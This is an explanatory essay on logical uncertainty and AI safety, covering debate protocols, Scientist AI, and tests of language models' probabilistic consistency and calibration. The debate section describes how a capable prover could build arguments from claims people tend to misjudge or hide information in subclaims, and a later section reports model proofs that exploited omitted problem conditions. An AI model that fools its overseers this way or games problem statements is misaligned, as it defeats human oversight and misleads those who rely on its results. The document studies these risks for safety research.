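A logical inductor eventually resists every polynomial-time trader, but nobody can calculate when. The estimator has to resist only tests the prover could carry out, on average over a given distribution of questions, and in return its error and size have explicit bounds. The proof starts with equal probabilities and corrects them whenever some test succeeds by δ or more. For three subclaims and a δ of 0.1, it needs at most 7,200 corrections.

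Brown-Cohen and colleagues took their standard from theoretical computer science and their method of correction, online gradient descent, from learning theory. They do not cite logical induction. Their work supports MIRI's view that safe AI may need a precise account of what makes probabilities good when computing power is limited, but it shows that researchers can develop a useful account without MIRI's theorems.

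### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build an AI that people can ask for probabilities. His nonprofit, LawZero, calls the design Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal argument for the design's safety.

The predictor takes a statement in ordinary language, mathematics or code and returns a probability that it is true. Its training data separate facts from assertions, so a web page claiming that the Earth is flat is recorded only as evidence that someone made the claim. Training pushes the predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad set of starting assumptions and a fixed body of data, and never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the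 same predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

The main safety theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would raise the risk of the harm too much despite the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the probability is at most one in 10,000. The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue informally that they are, but acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either in practice.

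In discussing R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In one example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users over 100 risky exchanges each, which can happen only if the guardrail misjudges all 10,000 exchanges. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper calls the 1% illustrative, and its theorem does not assume independence. This caution is necessary because a hidden common cause could invalidate the estimate, as it could ARC's estimate for three one-in-a-million conditions. For example, a predictor's false belief that gradual persuasion is harmless could produce all 10,000 mistakes.

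The wider argument also assumes that the true model of the world is among the predictor's hypotheses, that nobody has selected the data to cause harm, and that the guardrail would be safe if it used the exact posterior. The argument does not cover misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or agents built around the predictor. Bengio and colleagues specify what the method for separating facts from assertions must achieve, but they do not provide a finished method.

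The predictor's target is the posterior, which the data and the starting assumptions fix exactly, so "the posterior probability of this harm is below 1%" is a mathematical claim. A logically omniscient predictor would give this claim a probability of 0 or 1, but a real one is logically uncertain and may give it a probability in between. To improve the predictor's estimate, a second component can suggest intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch, for the predictor to assess first.

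Bengio and colleagues treat the remaining gap as an approximation error and recommend a safety margin. If the predictor is always within 0.3 percentage points of the posterior, an operator who accepts a risk of up to 1% should require an estimate below 0.7%. They assume that the error shrinks towards zero with more computation, and prove that the predictor is then rarely confident where the posterior is not. But they leave the size of the error for a given amount of computation to future work, so an operator wouldn't know how large to make the margin. The theorem on debate is stronger in this respect because it relates the estimator's error to its computing power.

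Asking for probabilities avoids one difficulty with rewarding true answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls an answer truthful if it is correct and honest if it reports the system's own best guess. Developers can't see a system's beliefs directly, so they might reward true answers and hope to get honest ones. According to a theorem in the paper, the two coincide in suitable environments if the system is capable enough and in a position to guess correctly. When the truth depends on a calculation the system can't carry out, its best guess may be wrong, and rewarding only true answers would then penalise honesty. A well-calibrated probability of 90% can be honest whether or not the claim turns out to be true.

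In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio argued that developers could turn the same predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice as he claims and think it may arrive too late to matter.

### Systems far above human ability

Yudkowsky and Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, according to gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*. Yudkowsky said that aligning superhuman AI was probably "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving, by then chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

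The prover-estimator theorem lends some support to Irving's optimism because it puts no limit on the prover's capability. The estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's, but it is also an AI, and the person only has to judge one simple claim at the end. If the theorem's conditions hold, the method should work as well for a system far above human ability as for a weak one.

But the theorem treats the person's judgements as correct, and stability gives only limited protection if they aren't. If people have a 1% chance of misjudging each of the simplest claims and ρ is 4, the possible error grows to 4% one level up, 16% two levels up and 64% three levels up. A prover can also choose how to split its claim, so one that understands people well could build an argument out of simple claims they tend to get wrong, even if their average error rate is low. A more capable system would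 probably be better at this.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the problems future protocols need to address include systematic human errors and the possibility that agents could hide information in their subclaims. Yudkowsky's claim was also about institutions. Even a protocol that solved both problems would help only if the companies building the most capable systems used it and acted on the results.

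## How trained models handle unsettled claims: tests of consistency and calibration, 2023 to 2026

Debate and Scientist AI both rely on an AI that can assign sound probabilities to claims it has not settled. Language models already produce a probability for almost any claim, although nobody trained them on a theory of logical uncertainty, and researchers have begun to test those probabilities. Many of the tests use forecasts of world events instead of mathematics, because the outcomes eventually become known, but the standards of consistency and calibration apply to both.

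### Consistency and calibration

A model's probabilities are consistent if they obey the rules of probability. For example, the probabilities it gives a claim and its negation should add up to 1. They are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims it rates at 70% turn out to be true. A tester can check consistency before any of the claims are settled, but needs many settled claims to check calibration.

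Neither consistency nor calibration guarantees the other. A model that answers 50% to every question passes many consistency checks but is useless. A model can also be perfectly calibrated but inconsistent. Suppose it gives 0.60 to each of ten claims, six of which are true, and 0.40 to each of ten other claims, four of which are true. It gives 0.50 to the negation of every claim. Of the twenty negations, 4 + 6 = 10 are true, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But its probabilities for each claim and its negation add up to 1.10 or 0.90 instead of 1.

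Anyone can profit from such a pair. Say the model gives 0.60 to a claim and 0.50 to its negation. For each sentence, a bettor sells the model a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, collecting $1.10 in total. Exactly one of the sentences is true, so the bettor pays out $1 and keeps 10 cents. Unlike most traders in logical induction, this bettor doesn't have to wait for a proof.

Even without new information, the model could also have reduced the total squared error of its two probabilities by moving them to 0.55 and 0.45. The total would fall from 0.41 to 0.405 if the claim is true, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it is false. This small gain is certain, but it applies to the two probabilities together, and the inconsistency is not enough to determine which of them was further from the truth.

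### Chess positions and early forecasts

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed testing systems whose answers people cannot grade by checking whether those answers are consistent. The paper began with chess, where the rules determine the value of every position but nobody can calculate most of the values. Fluri and colleagues compared the ratings that Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any human, gave to positions that must have the same value. For instance, rotating the board does not change the value of a position without pawns or castling rights. In 2016, an Open Philanthropy adviser had suggested similar research on the Go program AlphaGo.

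Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In 200,000 random positions without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board changed the rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but once that move was made, its estimate fell to 0%. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that looked for bad cases found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling did, so a low average failure rate is a poor guide to what a determined adversary could find.

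Language models did much worse at forecasting. The probabilities they gave for an event and its negation should have added up to 1, but the sum was off by more than 0.2 in 52.6% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 10.9% for GPT-4. On a harder check based on Bayes' theorem, GPT-3.5 failed 68.6% of the time and GPT-4 failed 58.8%. Instructing GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first cut its failures on negation to 2.9%, but its failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

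Fluri and colleagues cite logical induction only for the point that a program can, in the limit, find inconsistencies that are quick to verify, but they say it is unclear whether anyone can find the important ones efficiently.

### Scoring forecasts by an arbitrageur's profit

The 2023 checks each had their own scale, which made them hard to compare. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) replaced these scales with the profit an arbitrageur could make by treating the model's probabilities as prices and exploiting their inconsistencies. If the prices never changed, the arbitrageur could repeat a winning bet forever, so the score assumes a market whose prices adjust with trading. An arbitrageur who moves the price of a claim from p to q gains ln q − ln p if the claim is true, and ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − p) if it is false. The score is the largest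 total gain the arbitrageur can guarantee in every logically possible outcome.

For a claim with probability a and a negation with probability b, the score is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Probabilities of 0.60 for a claim and 0.50 for its negation score about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing a check. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but they score about 0.057. The first implies an 11% chance that the claim is false and the second a 1% chance, which is a much bigger disagreement than between 40% and 50%.

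Paleka and colleagues used ten kinds of check. One requires that the probability of A times the probability of B given A equal the probability of both. Most models answered 5,000 groups of related questions, with each question asked separately. The questions came from forecasting websites and news articles and concerned events in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from the websites and 52% on those from the news.

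More consistent models tended to be more accurate, but the strength of the correlation varied greatly between checks. The table shows how several measures correlated with forecasting error across models.

| Measure | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency on "A", "B given A" and "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Inconsistency on negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Inconsistency on all ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
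| Error rate on a general-knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The combined score predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam did, so much of the connection may exist because stronger models do better at everything. A further experiment by Paleka and colleagues supports this reading. They built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and replaced its answers with the prices an arbitrageur would have set. The forecaster was more consistent on the checks it was built around, but it did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

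Training for accuracy seems to improve consistency more than training for consistency improves accuracy. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers rewarded a model for forecasting real outcomes. An arbitrageur could then make less profit from the model's forecasts on the 2024 checks, although the researchers had not trained it for consistency. This is some evidence for the objection that learning can supply what the theory was meant to provide, at least for forecasts whose outcomes become known.

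### Consistency in recent models

Individual checks can miss inconsistencies that involve many claims at once. Andrews proposes a complete test based on de Finetti's theorem. For any finite set of claims with known logical relations, a standard optimisation method finds the bet against the model's probabilities with the largest guaranteed profit. If no bet guarantees a profit, the probabilities are coherent, and no other consistency test of the same answers could find a fault. Andrews notes that logical induction applies a related ban on exploitation to logical statements.

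Andrews and Sarkar (2026) applied the test to 15 models in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. Each model saw 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and gave probabilities for 14 events about the next day's return, each in a separate session. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 to one range of returns and 0.3833 to the neighbouring range, which add up to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. A bettor could lock in a profit of about 1.1 cents by dividing a $1 stake equally among three bets. On the same scale, the pair of 0.60 and 0.50 would yield 5 cents.

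The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 19.9 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Mistral's result is about as bad as giving 0.70 to both a claim and its negation. Accuracy varied much less. The Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 or 0), ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. Still, the most consistent models again tended to be the most accurate.

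Andrews and Sarkar then studied GPT-OSS-120B in more detail. Its answers became more inconsistent when they added irrelevant remarks to the question, such as a mention of having had coffee that morning. Some remarks raised the inconsistency about tenfold. Asking for all 14 probabilities in one session nearly eliminated the inconsistency. In five repeated runs, 95% of the answers were identical, so random variation was not the main cause. The model can evidently make its probabilities consistent when it is given all the claims together, but its separate answers don't seem to come from a single stable set of beliefs.

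This test is harder to apply to mathematics. It requires a list of the logically possible combinations of outcomes, which is easy to write for stock returns. For unproved conjectures, writing the full list would require knowing the answers, and only probabilities of 0 and 1 would pass. A tester has to use the relations that people have proved so far, much as logical induction judges traders by the worlds that remain plausible on a given day. For example, if one-way functions (which are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, then P ≠ NP. A model should therefore give their existence no more probability than it gives P ≠ NP, and a tester can check this while both claims are still open.

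### A model's forecasts of its own proofs

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues tested calibration on open mathematical problems in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026). In August 2026 they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses calculus to study curved shapes. The model chose conjectures it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and stated a probability for each. It then worked on them until September 1. The researchers excluded 13 problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated.

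The model's average forecast for the other 87 was 61.7%, which implies about 54 successes. It resolved 9, other people resolved 3 more, and 75 stayed open. The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by answering 50% every time. About 60% of the claims that a calibrated forecaster rates at 60% turn out to be true, even if it discards everything it rated lower, so the way the model chose the problems does not explain its overconfidence.

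The forecasts were still useful for ranking the conjectures. The model resolved 4 (24%) of the 17 it had rated at 75% or higher, but only 5 (7%) of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible first step for a complete proof. It gave its highest forecast, 90%, to a problem that reduced to a set of inequalities it could not prove.

These results cover one model in one branch of mathematics, and the outcomes are not fully independent because some of the problems were solved by the same argument. The forecasts were also about whether the model would succeed, not whether each conjecture is true. A mathematician can reasonably be 95% sure that a conjecture is true and see only a 1% chance of proving it this month. Testing a model's confidence that conjectures are true would require many conjectures that are settled after the model gives its probabilities.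 AI is now settling conjectures fast enough to make such a test practical.

### What the proofs of 2026 show

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was for decades a standard example of an unsettled claim. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checked Lean code. According to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), the Lean community announced its "full confidence" in the proof a day later.

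MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account of the discovery. Alpöge began with an easier version of the problem, then steered the work towards a setting in which two ideas might be combined. Claude made a key suggestion near the end. Nothing in the summary suggests that logical induction played a part.

The proof is very strong evidence that training can produce outstanding mathematical ability without a theory of logical uncertainty. It doesn't refute MIRI's main argument, because Soares and Fallenstein accepted that people might build powerful AI with poorly understood methods but doubted that it would be safe.

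The proof is much weaker evidence about reliability, because anyone can verify it with a proof checker without trusting whoever found it. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof on each independent attempt. After 500 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of having produced at least one, and the checker discards the failures, so the published record would contain no errors even though the system was wrong 99% of the time. The proof also doesn't show what probability Claude would have given the hypothesis beforehand, or whether that probability would have been reliable.

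Readers still have to judge work that no computer has checked. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors in less than a day. The number with errors could be higher, since nobody could have read all the manuscripts by then. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports OpenAI's count of computer-checked results as 300, for 719 manuscripts.

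A proof can also pass checking without establishing what the person who posed the problem intended. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, two of the model's answers exploited the omission of conditions from the written problems. In one, setting a number to zero made an equation impose no real restriction. The answers were correct for the problems as written, but the researchers did not count them as successes. Proving that an AI system is safe would involve the same difficulty on a larger scale, because defining "safe" is much harder than stating a conjecture in geometry.

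### Getting easy questions right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured reliability directly with a benchmark of 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

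| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, mathematics and algorithms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, its 97.8% success rate would produce 16 correct answers in a row only 70% of the time. The actual rate is much higher because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. Asking one of those questions again would produce the same wrong answer, so a user who took the agreement as a sign of truth would be misled.

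Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already failed, so these error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary easy questions. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects in a picture, account for 73% of the wrong answers, and the benchmark contains no open conjectures. Still, the results show how much thinking time can matter for questions that reasoning can settle. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score for 16 correct answers fell from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics and algorithms, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% in vision.

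A model that could detect when it was likely to be wrong could warn its users. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The study did not measure how often the models hedged when they were right, so these figures don't show whether the hedging was a useful warning.

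### Opposite expectations about P versus NP

P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It was still open on December 3, 2026, according to Quanta Magazine. Two leading complexity theorists disagree about how close an answer is. After a run of AI results in the field, Scott Aaronson wrote in a November 2026 blog post of feeling "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Lance Fortnow, in "Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown" (December 2026), stood by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine".

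Both expect P ≠ NP to be true and disagree only about when someone will prove it. Each view is consistent, so a bettor could not make a guaranteed profit from either one alone. Consistency does constrain a forecaster who gives probabilities for several dates. Suppose a model gave 0.40 to a proof of P ≠ NP by 2030 and 0.30 to one by 2040. A bettor could sell it the first claim and buy the second for a guaranteed profit of at least 10 cents, because a proof by 2030 is also a proof by 2040. Probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60 would rule out that bet, but both could still be far too high or far too low. A proof next year would show that Aaronson was closer on this question, but a single outcome is almost no evidence about how well calibrated either forecaster is.
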